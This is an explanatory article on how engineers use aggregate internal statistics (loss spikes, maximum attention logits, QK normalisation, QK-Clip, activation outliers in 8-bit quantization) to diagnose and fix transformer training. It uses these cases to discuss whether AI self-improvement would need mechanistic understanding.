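# Monitoring a neural network's internal statistics: is it understanding, and does AI self-improvement need more?

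## What can be measured inside a network, and what is in dispute

Statistical monitoring means tracking aggregate numbers from inside a neural network while it trains, such as the typical size of its intermediate values or the largest score it assigns to any pair of words. Engineers use these numbers to catch a training run that is going wrong and to decide what to change, mostly without knowing what the network computes. People disagree about whether this counts as understanding the network. They also disagree about whether an AI would have to understand its own workings before it could improve itself, a larger question that depends on the first.

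Simon, Kunin and colleagues point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that an experimenter can record every number in a network at every step of training. Even so, in their view, networks are hard to explain because they have so many parts, which interact in complicated ways. They concede that people still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error.

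### The parts of a transformer

Almost every large language model is a transformer, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for translation. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, an ordered list of $d$ numbers. That paper's base model had $d = 512$. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes two models, the larger of which has $d = 7{,}168$ and 61 layers.

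Each layer first runs attention, which moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward network, which transforms every token's vector separately. Both steps mostly involve multiplying by large matrices. The numbers in those matrices are the network's weights. Training adjusts them, and they stay fixed when people use the finished model. The network's activations are the numbers it computes from an input using those weights, so they change with the input.

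A layer adds its output to the vector it receives instead of replacing it, an arrangement that Vaswani and colleagues call a residual connection. Engineers now call the running sum carried through the layers the residual stream. This matters for monitoring because if an early layer adds a huge number to one entry of the vector, that entry stays huge until a later layer subtracts it.

Attention takes place in separate units, the heads. Put the token vectors into a table $X$ with $n$ rows, one per token, and $d$ columns. A head multiplies $X$ by three weight matrices of its own to get $Q = XW_Q$, $K = XW_K$ and $V = XW_V$, and then computes

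$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Row $i$ of $Q$ is the query of token $i$, row $j$ of $K$ is the key of token $j$, and row $j$ of $V$ is that token's value. Queries and keys serve only for comparison; the values are what the head passes on. The number $d_k$ is the length of a query or key, 64 in the 2017 model. The product $QK^{\top}$ (where $K^{\top}$ is $K$ with its rows and columns swapped) is an $n$-by-$n$ table that holds the dot product of every query with every key. Dividing an entry of it by $\sqrt{d_k}$ gives the attention logit $z_{ij}$, the raw score between token $i$ and token $j$. Softmax then turns each row of logits into shares of attention, which are positive and add up to 1:

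$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{\sum_{m} e^{z_{im}}}$$

The head's output for token $i$ is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its share. In a language model, the head sets the logits of later tokens to minus infinity before computing these shares, so no token can use the text after it. A layer runs many heads in parallel (eight in the 2017 transformer), joins their outputs, multiplies the result by one more matrix and adds it to the residual stream.

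Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 100 to every logit in a row doesn't change the shares. It also exaggerates those differences. Logits of 2 and 0 give shares of 88% and 12%, while logits of 20 and 0 give the second token a share of about two billionths. At that extreme, small changes to the logits barely move the shares, so training gets almost no signal to correct them. Vaswani and colleagues suspected this problem, so they divided the dot products by $\sqrt{d_k}$. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. Its typical size is therefore 8 when $d_k = 64$, and the division brings it back to 1. That calculation suits a network at the start of training, but the logits can still grow once training has changed $W_Q$ and $W_K$.

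Normalisation layers keep the size of the vectors in check. A common form, RMSNorm, divides each entry of a token's vector by the root mean square of all its entries:

$$y_i = \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k} x_k^2+\epsilon}}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Normalisation fixes the vector's overall length but doesn't change the relative sizes of its entries. A typical entry comes out near 1. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, calculates that an entry much larger than all the others can still come close to $\sqrt{d}$, about 90 for a vector of 8,192 entries.

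After the last layer, a final matrix turns each vector into output logits, one for every token in the vocabulary, and another softmax converts these to probabilities for the next token. The loss for one prediction is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the token that followed. The training loss is the average over a batch of text. A loss of 0.9 corresponds to a probability of about 41% on the right token. Spreading the probability evenly over 128,000 tokens would give a loss of about 11.8.

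After each batch, an optimiser adjusts the weights using the gradient, which gives how much a small change in each weight would raise or lower the loss. The optimiser is usually some version of Adam, which keeps running averages of past gradients ($m$) and of their squares ($v$), and moves each weight by $-\eta\, m/(\sqrt{v}+\epsilon)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Each step therefore depends on recent batches as well as the current one.

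A training run diverges when its loss rises and does not recover. A loss spike is a sudden jump in loss that may subside on its own. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling models, distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which can lower benchmark results almost to the level of random guessing.

### Three ways of working on a network

An engineer with a failing run can use black-box tuning, which means changing the learning rate, the data or the design and judging the change only by the loss or by benchmark results. Statistical monitoring adds aggregate measurements from inside the network, such as norms (the overall sizes of vectors or matrices), maximum attention logits and the distribution of activations. Mechanistic understanding is much more demanding, since it requires knowing which features and steps inside the trained network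 produce its behaviour.

PaLM, the 540-billion-parameter language model that Google presented in 2022, is a clear case of black-box tuning. *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog, Albert and colleagues, 2023) reports that the model's loss spiked dozens of times during training, while *COPUS* (2026), a paper on batch sizes, puts the count at roughly 20. Each time, Google's engineers went back to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the run, from about 100 steps before the spike. They skipped some 200 to 500 batches, which covered the data from just before and during the spike, and the spike did not return.

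To test whether bad data had caused the spike, the engineers fed the skipped batches to the model again later. No spike appeared, so the data alone had not caused it, though those batches may still have been necessary. Molybog and colleagues infer that certain batches had interfered with the state of the run when they arrived. The Ling engineers have since built a routine that fits this explanation. When a spike occurs, they discard the update and put the same data back into later batches at random.

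A newer experiment casts doubt on skipping batches as a fix for loss spikes. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) caused spikes in small models by raising the learning rate. Skipping the triggering batches and restoring the optimiser's earlier state only postponed the next spike. Masking the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss suppressed the visible spikes, but the models then learned less well. These results may not carry over to every modern design, because the spikes were fast ones in models whose normalisation layers had no adjustable scale, and adding one greatly reduced them.

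Engineers still restart runs based on the loss. The monitor on the 375-billion-parameter model in *K2-Horizon* uses only the loss. Every 30 minutes it checks the last 35 minutes of training, and if the loss stays above 0.97 for ten consecutive steps and peaks above 1.2, it returns the run to the last checkpoint before the trouble. In 40 cases the run had to go back further than the latest checkpoint. Near step 199,555 the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18, far worse than uniform guessing. When the run was resumed from step 199,500, five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked there. A rollback to step 196,000 got the run past that point, but spikes returned a few hundred steps later. Near step 200,520 the run resumed from one checkpoint more than forty times and moved on only after a deeper rollback. If the replays used the same batches, this agrees with Google's check,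 since whether the same text caused a spike depended on the network's state, though the rollbacks did not reveal what that state was.

The loss is also a late signal. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a fault can build up inside a network while the loss still looks healthy. Large projects therefore track the norms of gradients and weights, the maximum attention logit, and attention entropy, which measures how evenly a head spreads its attention. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a dedicated server built to log signals from the optimiser and from parts of the network throughout training, and credits it with helping to limit the run to a single loss spike. The team did not train a comparison model without the server, so its contribution is hard to judge.

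Engineers can in principle record everything inside a network, but doing so is sometimes awkward in practice. FlashAttention, the fast program that most models now use to compute attention, never writes out the full table of logits. To read the largest logit, engineers must alter the program or repeat part of the computation, and Huang and colleagues consider both unacceptable in a large run.

*DeepSeek-V4* shows how such measurements can help engineers fix a training problem. Rollbacks rescued DeepSeek's runs for a while, but the spikes kept coming back. The engineers then noticed that spikes consistently accompanied outliers, or abnormally large values, in the mixture-of-experts layers. Each of these layers holds many feed-forward networks, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The engineers clamped some of the values inside these networks to between −10 and 10. When a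 spike occurred, they also had the router temporarily use slightly older weights to make its choices. Both measures steadied training without making the model worse, though the engineers say they lack a full theory of why.

The same kind of number can also mislead. *Spectral Alignment as Predictor of Loss Explosion in Neural Network Training* (2025) argues that single summary figures are ambiguous, and Chen and colleagues supply an example. In their runs with AdamW, a standard version of Adam, the output logits grew whether the final matrix worked in 32-bit precision or in a coarser 16-bit format, but only the 16-bit runs failed. An engineer watching only the size of the logits could not have told which runs would fail. Part of the growth is a drift shared by all the logits, which softmax ignores, so it would be harmless in exact arithmetic. Rounding makes it dangerous, because a 16-bit format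 stores large numbers less precisely and can lose the small differences between logits that determine the prediction.

None of this identifies a feature or a step in the network's computation, which is what mechanistic interpretability tries to do. Simon and colleagues compare that field to biology and want a counterpart to physics, a "learning mechanics" that would predict the coarse statistics of training from first principles. The comparison is useful because people use "understanding a network" to mean both understanding how it trains and understanding how the trained network computes. A theory of why logits grow explains the training process, but it can be complete and correct without explaining how the trained network translates a sentence or adds two numbers.

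### The argument about self-improvement

Some hold that an AI could improve itself only by understanding its own weights. They argue that a model's abilities lie in these billions of numbers, which nobody can read as a programmer reads code, and that an AI would have to change them on purpose to make itself better, which it cannot do without knowing what they do. Monitoring is relevant to this last step because, if engineers repair and improve networks by watching a few aggregate numbers, an AI might do the same, to a successor if not to itself, with no more understanding than the engineers have. A defender of the argument can answer that rescuing a training run adds no new ability, or that picking the right number to watch already takes some understanding. The dispute also depends on what "itself" covers. In *No Second Run* (2026), a report by SII and Xinxu AI on training a language model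 with the help of AI agents, the thing that improves is the whole project, including its researchers and infrastructure, and explicitly not the model in training.

How far a given case supports either side depends on the answers to five questions:

- What did the engineers measure?
- What did they change?
- What did they know at the time?
- What did someone explain later?
- What did the explanation add?

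Google's engineers measured PaLM's loss during training, changed the restart point and the batches, and concluded that the data alone did not cause the spikes. A year later, Molybog and colleagues proposed an explanation. They trained four models and saw prominent spikes in the largest, with 546 billion parameters, moderate instability at 65 billion, and no explosive divergence in the two smaller ones. They attribute the instability to the Adam optimizer, whose steps can become large while pointing in a direction almost unrelated to the one that lowers the loss. They trace this to gradients that stop being independent from one batch to the next.

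The theory from Molybog and colleagues added another statistic to monitor, the distribution of the entries in Adam's update. In healthy training these entries follow a bell curve, which correlated gradients can distort. Molybog and colleagues grant that confirming the theory would require a comparable run with a different optimiser, and PaLM itself used a modified Adafactor, a relative of Adam. Even if the theory is right, it explains the optimiser's behaviour without reference to what PaLM's weights compute.

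## Attention scores that grow until training diverges

Google's engineers rescued PaLM by watching its loss. Another kind of failure shows up sooner, in the attention logits, which keep growing until training diverges. This is probably the best case for statistical monitoring, because engineers have used one number, the largest logit, to both diagnose and predict the failure. In one very large model, a program used the same number to correct the weights automatically.

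### From growing weights to stuck heads

A logit comes from multiplying a query by a key, and training changes the weights behind both. Normalisation usually keeps the vectors entering a head at a steady size, so very large logits mostly have to come from growth in $W_Q$ and $W_K$. If training multiplies both matrices by $c$, the queries and keys each become $c$ times as long, and every logit grows by $c^2$:

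$$\frac{(c\,q_i)\cdot(c\,k_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}} = c^2 z_{ij}$$

Suppose a head is choosing between two tokens with logits of 2 and 0. Doubling or tripling both matrices has these effects:

| Both matrices multiplied by | Logits | Share of the first token ($a_1$) | $a_1 a_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 0 | 88.1% | 0.105 |
| 2 | 8 and 0 | 99.97% | 0.00034 |
| 3 | 18 and 0 | 99.9999985% | 0.000000015 |

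The last column shows how well the head can still learn. To shift attention from one token to another, training has to send a correction back through the softmax, and the correction is scaled by how strongly the shares respond to the logits:

$$\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial z_m} = a_j\,(\delta_{jm} - a_m)$$

Here $\delta_{jm}$ is 1 if $j = m$ and 0 otherwise. With two tokens, each of these derivatives is $a_1 a_2$ or its negative, which is close to zero once one token has nearly all the attention. Tripling the matrices makes $a_1 a_2$ about seven million times smaller. The gradient that reaches the query is also multiplied by the keys, but they are only three times as long, which barely offsets the decrease. With so little gradient, the head keeps attending to the same token whether or not that token is useful.

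Near-ties between large logits may help explain why the loss would rise, which a stuck head does not explain by itself. If two tokens have logits of 400 and 398, the head splits its attention 88% to 12%, just as it did with 2 and 0, but now a 1% increase in the second logit reverses the split. In a near-tie, the softmax still passes gradients, and the oversized keys magnify them. The same head can therefore get almost no gradient on most tokens and a very large one on a few. This would fit earlier reports, cited in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025), that the maximum logit rises steadily, often almost linearly, and leads to overly peaked attention and gradient spikes.

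### The 22-billion-parameter vision transformer

A team at Google Research hit this problem when scaling up a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. The largest earlier vision transformer that used all its weights on every input had 4 billion parameters. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) reports that at around 8 billion, the training loss diverged after a few thousand steps. The team traced the divergence to extremely large attention logits, which made attention almost one-hot, with nearly all of it on one patch and its entropy close to zero.

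They stopped it with QK normalisation, which rescales the queries and keys before the head compares them:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{\mathrm{LN}(XW_Q)\,\mathrm{LN}(XW_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

LN stands for LayerNorm, which normally subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its spread. The team left out the subtraction, which makes their version essentially RMSNorm. They took the idea from Justin Gilmer and colleagues, whose work on training instabilities was unpublished at the time.

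Normalisation works because it limits the size of the logits. Each head in the 22-billion-parameter model has queries and keys of 128 entries, and normalisation gives them all a length of $\sqrt{128}$ however large the weights become. A dot product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, so after the usual division by $\sqrt{128}$, no logit can exceed $\sqrt{128}$, or about 11.3, unless a learned scale follows the normalisation. Attention can still be sharp within this limit. The model reads 256 patches per image, and if one has a logit of 11.3 and the other 255 have logits of zero, the first gets 99.7% of the attention.

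The team compared 8-billion-parameter runs with and without QK normalisation, and the normalised run did not diverge. This is good evidence that the fix works at that size. They then trained the full model for 177,000 steps. To find the fix, the engineers needed to know the formula for attention and which quantity in it had grown too large, but not what any attention head responded to in the images.

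### Predicting a divergence before it happens

Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, reproduced in small language models a failure that had been seen at 8 billion parameters, a scale few researchers can afford to study. They trained the small models for 100,000 steps at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3, and the attention logits grew in the same way at the high end of that range. Without QK normalisation, larger models diverged at lower learning rates, but with it a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained successfully even at 0.3.

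To compare designs, they averaged how far the final loss exceeded the best loss across the range of learning rates, counting a failed run as no worse than an untrained model. They call this average learning-rate sensitivity. QK normalisation lowered it, though it still rose with model size. A popular scheme for keeping the best learning rate constant as models widen did not remove the need for normalisation, and neither did dividing the dot products by $d_k$ instead of $\sqrt{d_k}$.

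Logits can grow because queries and keys get longer or because they point in more similar directions, and measurements by Wortsman and colleagues support the first explanation. They therefore suspect the quadratic effect described above, in which modest growth in the weights produces much larger growth in the logits. When they replaced softmax with a function that treats each logit separately, the instability still appeared. Saturated softmax therefore can't be what starts the growth or the whole reason that runs fail, even if it explains why an ordinary head gets stuck.

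To make the prediction, the researchers recorded the maximum logit in the first layer, where it was typically largest, for models of several sizes. They took the reading at step 2,000, while the learning rate was still warming up. Readings from well before that step were of little use, and well after it the unstable runs had already diverged. For each learning rate, they fitted a quadratic curve to the maximum logit against model size.

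Every run whose maximum attention logit exceeded 10,000 had diverged. The curve for a learning rate of 0.01 suggested that the maximum would pass 10,000 at the next model size, 4.8 billion parameters, so the team trained a model of that size without QK normalisation. It diverged as predicted, and its maximum logit was close to the value on the curve.

This was only one successful forecast, and the researchers had chosen the threshold of 10,000 by looking at which runs had failed. Large logits might also have been a by-product of high learning rates and large models, while something else caused the failures. To test this, the researchers took a network with only 10 million parameters and rescaled its queries and keys to force the maximum logit to roughly a chosen value. The network's loss began to worsen when the maximum logit was about 1,000. At 10,000, it did worse than a model with no attention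 or feed-forward layers, which can predict each token only from the one before it.

This is much stronger evidence than the correlation, since the researchers changed only the size of the logits. The experiment still does not reproduce a real failure exactly, because they imposed large logits on the network, whereas in a diverging run the logits grow along with everything else, and perhaps in only a few heads.

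The same method also revealed a poorly documented problem. As models grew, the typical size of their gradients fell towards $10^{-8}$, the usual value of the constant $\epsilon$ in Adam's update. When gradients are that small, $\epsilon$ makes up much of the number Adam divides by, so the weights barely move. In a 4.8-billion-parameter model trained at a learning rate of 0.3, lowering $\epsilon$ to $10^{-15}$ improved the loss, while raising it to $10^{-6}$ made the run diverge.

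Here the researchers could also explain the trend. The vectors entering the final normalisation layer may grow with model size and learning rate, and that layer shrinks the gradients passing back through it in proportion to the vectors' size.

### QK-Clip: from a measurement to a change in the weights

QK normalisation is part of a network's design and acts on every query and key, including those in heads whose attention scores never grow too large. For its model Kimi K2, the Chinese company Moonshot AI chose to intervene only when a measurement showed a need. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 1 trillion parameters, of which it uses 32 billion for each token. The company trained it with Muon, an optimiser that updates a weight matrix as a whole, whereas Adam adjusts each weight separately. Muon orthogonalises the update, which roughly means that it evens out the update's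 strength across directions so that a few don't dominate.

Muon helped the model learn more from each token of training data, but it also made the logits grow. *论文专题讲解:Kimi K2* (charles2530, 2025), a Chinese-language guide to the technical report, says they soon passed 1,000 in a mid-sized test model. The guide also explains why the team rejected two existing remedies. QK normalisation did not suit K2's form of attention, which saves memory by never writing out the full keys during inference. Capping the logits acts only after the head has computed them, and *Read on Kimi-K2* (jianyuh, 2025) adds that the underlying dot products can keep growing before the cap applies.

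The team's answer was QK-Clip. After each training step, the program looks up the largest logit that each head produced in that step, $S_{\max}$, and compares it with a threshold $\tau$, which was 100 in K2. If the maximum is higher, the program shrinks that head's query and key weights:

$$\eta = \min\left(\frac{\tau}{S_{\max}},\,1\right), \qquad W_Q \leftarrow \sqrt{\eta}\;W_Q, \qquad W_K \leftarrow \sqrt{\eta}\;W_K$$

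Kimi's announcement gives a more general form, where a parameter $\alpha$ splits the correction between the two matrices as $\eta^{\alpha}$ and $\eta^{1-\alpha}$. The square roots shown here are the case $\alpha = 1/2$.

Suppose a head's largest logit is 400. Then $\eta = 100/400 = 1/4$, whose square root is 1/2, so the program halves both matrices. Queries and keys become half as long, so every logit in the head falls to a quarter of its value, and the largest falls from 400 to 100.

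The clip shrinks the other logits too. Suppose the top two were 400 and 396. Ignoring all other tokens, the head gave the first token 98% of its attention. After the clip the logits are 100 and 99, and the split is 73% to 27%. The product $a_1 a_2$, which governs how well the head can learn, becomes about eleven times larger. The clip therefore helps a nearly stuck head learn, but it also makes the head's attention less focused, and the rule uses no information about what that focus was for.

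K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. In the first 70,000 steps, the program clipped 12.7% of the heads at least once, as charles2530 reports from the appendix. After that, every head stayed below the threshold, so clipping stopped. The evidence that K2 would have failed without clipping comes mainly from the mid-sized model, whose logits grew rapidly, because K2's smooth run alone does not prove it.

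The rule also depends on reading the maximum logit of every head at every step. Huang and colleagues consider such readings impractical in large runs that use FlashAttention, but Moonshot's engineers must have found the overhead acceptable for K2.

QK-Clip is relevant to whether AI self-improvement needs more than monitoring because it is a small example of software improving a network without anyone, human or machine, having worked out what the adjusted weights compute. The program uses a single statistic to change the weights of particular heads, with no person deciding each case. Each clip only helps prevent divergence, but the mechanism let Moonshot use an optimiser that learns more from the same data, so the finished model probably gained from it. People still had to design the rule, using their knowledge of the attention formula, which is the same for every head in every transformer.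 In that formula, a logit is a product of two quantities, so scaling each by the square root of the required reduction factor brings the maximum down to exactly the threshold.

### Where the repairs fell short

Normalising queries and keys does not always stop attention logits from growing. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026), from Shanghai AI Lab and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, describes an 8.9-billion-parameter language model built on the design of OLMo-3-7B. That design normalises the queries of all the heads in a layer together, as one long vector, and does the same with the keys. When the team trained the model with Muon, the attention logits still kept growing. A few heads had far larger query and key weights than the rest, and the gradient norm eventually spiked.

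A calculation shows how this can happen. The model has 32 heads with 128 entries each, so each layer's query vector has 4,096 entries. Layer-wise normalisation fixes the length of the whole vector at $\sqrt{4096} = 64$ but leaves the heads to divide it up. If they share it equally, each head's query has a length of $\sqrt{128}$ and its logits cannot exceed 11.3, as in the vision transformer. If one head takes nearly all of the length in both the queries and the keys, its largest logit can approach

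$$\frac{64 \times 64}{\sqrt{128}} \approx 362$$

That is 32 times the equal-share limit, even before any learned scale raises it further.

The engineers compared matched runs with Muon and AdamW. A standard model trained with Muon showed the same instability, so their new architecture was not the cause. They then replaced the layer-wise normalisation with a separate one for each head, which kept the logits and the size of the queries and keys within bounds. In 2023, Wortsman and colleagues had already found that per-head normalisation performed better with AdamW, but there the two methods differed only in how well they worked.

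The Shanghai team think Muon makes the difference because it updates a whole matrix at once, which links the changes to different heads, while layer-wise normalisation limits only their combined size. The experiment shows that the combination is unstable but doesn't directly test this explanation.

The team nevertheless kept the layer-wise version in all their main runs to allow a fair comparison with OLMo-3-7B. Their model trained on 5.73 trillion tokens and scored 2.45 points higher than OLMo-3-7B on average after the first stage of training. Growing logits are therefore a warning sign, but a run that shows them can still produce a good model.

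A second case from 2026 shows that an internal monitor can reveal a problem while the loss looks normal. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2026) describes models that read the labelled rows of a table and predict the missing labels in the others. The largest has only 214 million parameters. In longer runs and larger models, the team noticed that the attention scales, the learned factors that multiply the logits, grew excessively.

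They tracked this growth from the weights alone, in a run without QK normalisation, by multiplying the largest singular value of the query matrix by that of the key matrix. A matrix's largest singular value is the most it can stretch any vector, so for inputs of a given size the product limits how large the logits can be. Engineers can compute it without changing the attention code, which avoids the FlashAttention problem, but it gives only an upper bound on the logits. In that run the product climbed, and then the gradient norm and the loss rose abruptly.

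Adding QK normalisation helped, but the team had put learned scales after it. One set multiplied the normalised queries and keys, and another multiplied the queries again. Training could still make the logits large by raising these scales instead of the weights, and it did so in the first layer of the part that compares rows. This time the loss stayed almost flat, so someone watching only the loss would have thought the run was healthy. The gradient norm rose only later.

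Qu and colleagues removed the extra scales and left one adjustable coefficient per head, with weight decay, a steady pull towards zero, to restrain it. Training became stable, and they could switch to faster 16-bit arithmetic. The number format itself turned out to matter too. In the models that predict quantities, one 16-bit format made the average coefficient in that first layer grow to about 30 times its value in another 16-bit format, and predictions got worse. (Rounding errors inside the attention program are a separate fault, with monitors of their own.)

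The team also proposed a reason for the growth. When a head spreads its attention widely, the value vectors it averages partly cancel out. For example, the average of 100 vectors of length 1, all at right angles to each other, has a length of only 0.1, while a head that picks one of them outputs a vector of length 1. Sharper attention can therefore make the head's output larger. If the larger output lowers the loss, training will favour still larger scales, which sharpen attention further.

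They tried to break this loop by normalising the output of attention before adding it to the residual stream. Training became stable, but accuracy fell in short trials, so they left the normalisation out of the released model. The stability is consistent with their hypothesis, though limiting a head's output could stabilise training for other reasons.

### What engineers knew about the heads

In all these cases the engineers could locate the problem. Wortsman's team usually found the largest logits in the first layer, and NVIDIA's team found theirs in the first layer of a stack. Moonshot's program identified individual heads and recorded how far each exceeded the limit. The engineers could do this without learning what the heads contributed to the model's predictions. NVIDIA's team came closest to explaining that when it suggested that some heads may benefit from concentrating on a few relevant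 rows. If so, a moderately large scale is useful, and the engineers' task is to keep it from growing uncontrollably.

The size of a head's logits is a poor guide to whether the head is unstable. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports measurements of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fully trained and widely used language model, on 24 prompts. Its largest logit was about 4,800, and 26 to 28 heads exceeded K2's threshold of 100. In the 10-million-parameter network of 2023, forcing the logits above 1,000 harmed learning. A trained model can evidently function with much larger logits, at least when they occur in a few heads that developed them gradually.

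Applying K2's threshold to this model would be drastic, because a head with a maximum of 4,800 would have all its logits divided by 48. The researchers instead set a separate limit for each head, 10% above the largest logit it produced in the first ten steps of further training. But they concluded that this kind of training did not need clipping, because the overall maximum stayed within 1% of its starting value.

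Their method relies on the difference between the weights of the model in training and those of a second copy, the teacher. Clipping shrank the weights of only one copy, which changed that difference abruptly, so the researchers had to scale the teacher's query weights by the same factor to cancel the effect.

The heads with logits above 100 were attention-sink heads, which direct much of their attention to a token that carries little information. Their large logits came from the biases, constant numbers that this model adds to its queries and keys. The maximum logit isn't enough to determine whether the 12.7% of heads that K2's program clipped were of the same kind. If they were, clipping mostly reduced their attention to uninformative tokens. If they were instead picking out a particular name or number from the text, clipping made them less precise, and later training had to correct for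 that.

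## How measurements of outliers and attention sinks led to fixes

Researchers have also used statistics of this kind to repair language models that were already trained. In 2022 they traced a failure in compressed models to a few activation dimensions with values many times larger than the rest. In 2023 they found that models failed on long texts because of the loss of the first few tokens, which receive a large share of the attention regardless of what they are. Researchers fixed both problems before anyone had established why networks develop these patterns.

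### How one large value ruins 8-bit rounding

Quantization stores a network's numbers in fewer bits to save memory and computation. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 175 billion parameters takes up 350 GB, which is more than four 80 GB graphics processors can hold. Using 8 bits per weight halves that. Rounding the weights alone saves memory, but fast 8-bit multiplication requires both inputs to be in 8 bits, so engineers have to round the activations too.

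The simplest method scales a group of numbers so that the largest becomes 127 or −127, and then rounds each one to a whole number. This amounts to rounding every number $x$ in the group to a multiple of a step size

$$\Delta = \frac{\max |x|}{127}$$

A single large value therefore sets the step size for all the others. Dettmers (2022), in *llm int8 and emergent features*, a blog post, illustrates the damage with a row of ten activations, the last of which is an outlier of −67:

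| Original value | After rounding, outlier left out | After rounding, outlier included |
|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |
| −0.23 | −0.23 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| −0.38 | −0.38 | −0.53 |
| −0.28 | −0.28 | −0.53 |
| −0.29 | −0.28 | −0.53 |
| −2.11 | −2.11 | −2.11 |
| 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| −0.53 | −0.53 | −0.53 |
| −67.0 | | −67.0 |

Without the outlier, the step size is 2.11/127, or about 0.017, and only two of the nine values change, each by 0.01. With the outlier, the step size is 67/127, or about 0.53. Three values then become zero, and four different values become identical, while the outlier keeps its value. The network repeats this rounding layer after layer, so the errors build up. Dettmers writes that a couple of layers are enough to reduce the information to noise.

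### Which dimensions hold the outliers

In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) measured the outliers in ten language models with 117 million to 13 billion parameters. They counted a dimension as an outlier feature if its values reached a magnitude of 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and for at least 6% of the tokens. Values in ordinary dimensions usually stay between −3.5 and 3.5.

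The team chose the cutoff of 6 because 8-bit models stopped losing accuracy once all values above it were handled separately. They set the other two limits so that their smallest model would show a single outlier. The definition therefore identifies values that make rounding less accurate, and it doesn't depend on what those values do for the model.

Six of the ten models show the trend:

| Model | Outlier dimensions | Layers affected | Tokens affected | Median size of the commonest outlier |
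|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 117 million | 1 | 25% | 6% | 7 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 2 | 41% | 35% | 9 |
| Meta, 2.7 billion | 5 | 52% | 18% | 16 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 6 | 62% | 28% | 17 |
| Meta, 6.7 billion | 6 | 100% | 75% | 40 |
| Meta, 13 billion | 7 | 100% | 73% | 58 |

In the model with 6.7 billion parameters, the outliers appear in every layer. A 2,048-token text produces about 150,000 of them, all in the same six dimensions. Models of this size typically have 4,096 dimensions, so the outliers occupy about 0.15% of the dimensions.

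Dettmers and colleagues describe a sudden shift between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, which is also where ordinary 8-bit rounding begins to fail. That range is less certain than it sounds, because the models at its two ends come from different organisations. The larger is Meta's, and Meta's next smaller model has 2.7 billion parameters, so the change could have come anywhere between 2.7 and 6.7 billion.

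The shift also looks gradual when the models are ordered by perplexity instead of size. Perplexity is $e^{L}$, where $L$ is the average loss, or roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. As perplexity falls, the number of outlier dimensions rises steadily. The team concluded that size is only one of several factors, which also include the amount and quality of the training data.

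To test whether the models need these dimensions, the researchers set them to zero and, for comparison, did the same to seven random dimensions. Zeroing the outliers raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000%, which adds between 1.9 and 2.4 to the loss, while zeroing the random dimensions raised it by about 0.1%. In a separate test, they zeroed the outliers in one layer at a time so that errors could not carry over between layers. The largest share of attention that a head gives to any token fell from about 40% on average to about 20%, while zeroing random dimensions lowered it by at most 0.3 percentage points.

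An experiment like this can show whether the model relies on a large value, which a monitor can't determine by reading the values. The result rules out simply deleting the outliers, but it doesn't establish what they are for. A dimension that sits near −60 for most tokens adds a large, nearly constant amount to everything computed from it, so removing it would disrupt the model even if it carried no information about the text.

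### Keeping a few dimensions in 16 bits

Giving each token its own step size does little good, because most tokens have outliers. The fix in *LLM.int8()* relies instead on the outliers always appearing in the same few dimensions. When a network multiplies activations $X$ by weights $W$, each entry of the result is a sum over dimensions, and a program can split that sum in two:

$$\sum_{k} X_{ik}W_{kj} \;=\; \underbrace{\sum_{k \in O} X_{ik}W_{kj}}_{\text{16-bit}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{k \notin O} X_{ik}W_{kj}}_{\text{8-bit}}$$

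Here $O$ is the set of dimensions in which any value reaches the cutoff of 6. The program computes the part involving these dimensions in 16 bits and the rest, more than 99.9% of the values, in 8 bits. Within the 8-bit part, each row of $X$ and each column of $W$ has its own step size. Handling the outliers separately takes only about 0.1% more memory.

The team tested the method on Meta's models by measuring perplexity on web text, where lower is better:

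| Parameters | 32-bit original | 8-bit, separate step sizes for rows and columns | LLM.int8() |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 25.65 | 35.84 | 25.83 |
| 2.7 billion | 14.43 | 14.98 | 14.44 |
| 6.7 billion | 13.30 | 14.13 | 13.24 |
| 13 billion | 12.45 | 16.48 | 12.45 |

Without the split, the 13-billion-parameter model did worse than the one half its size. With it, the model matched the original.

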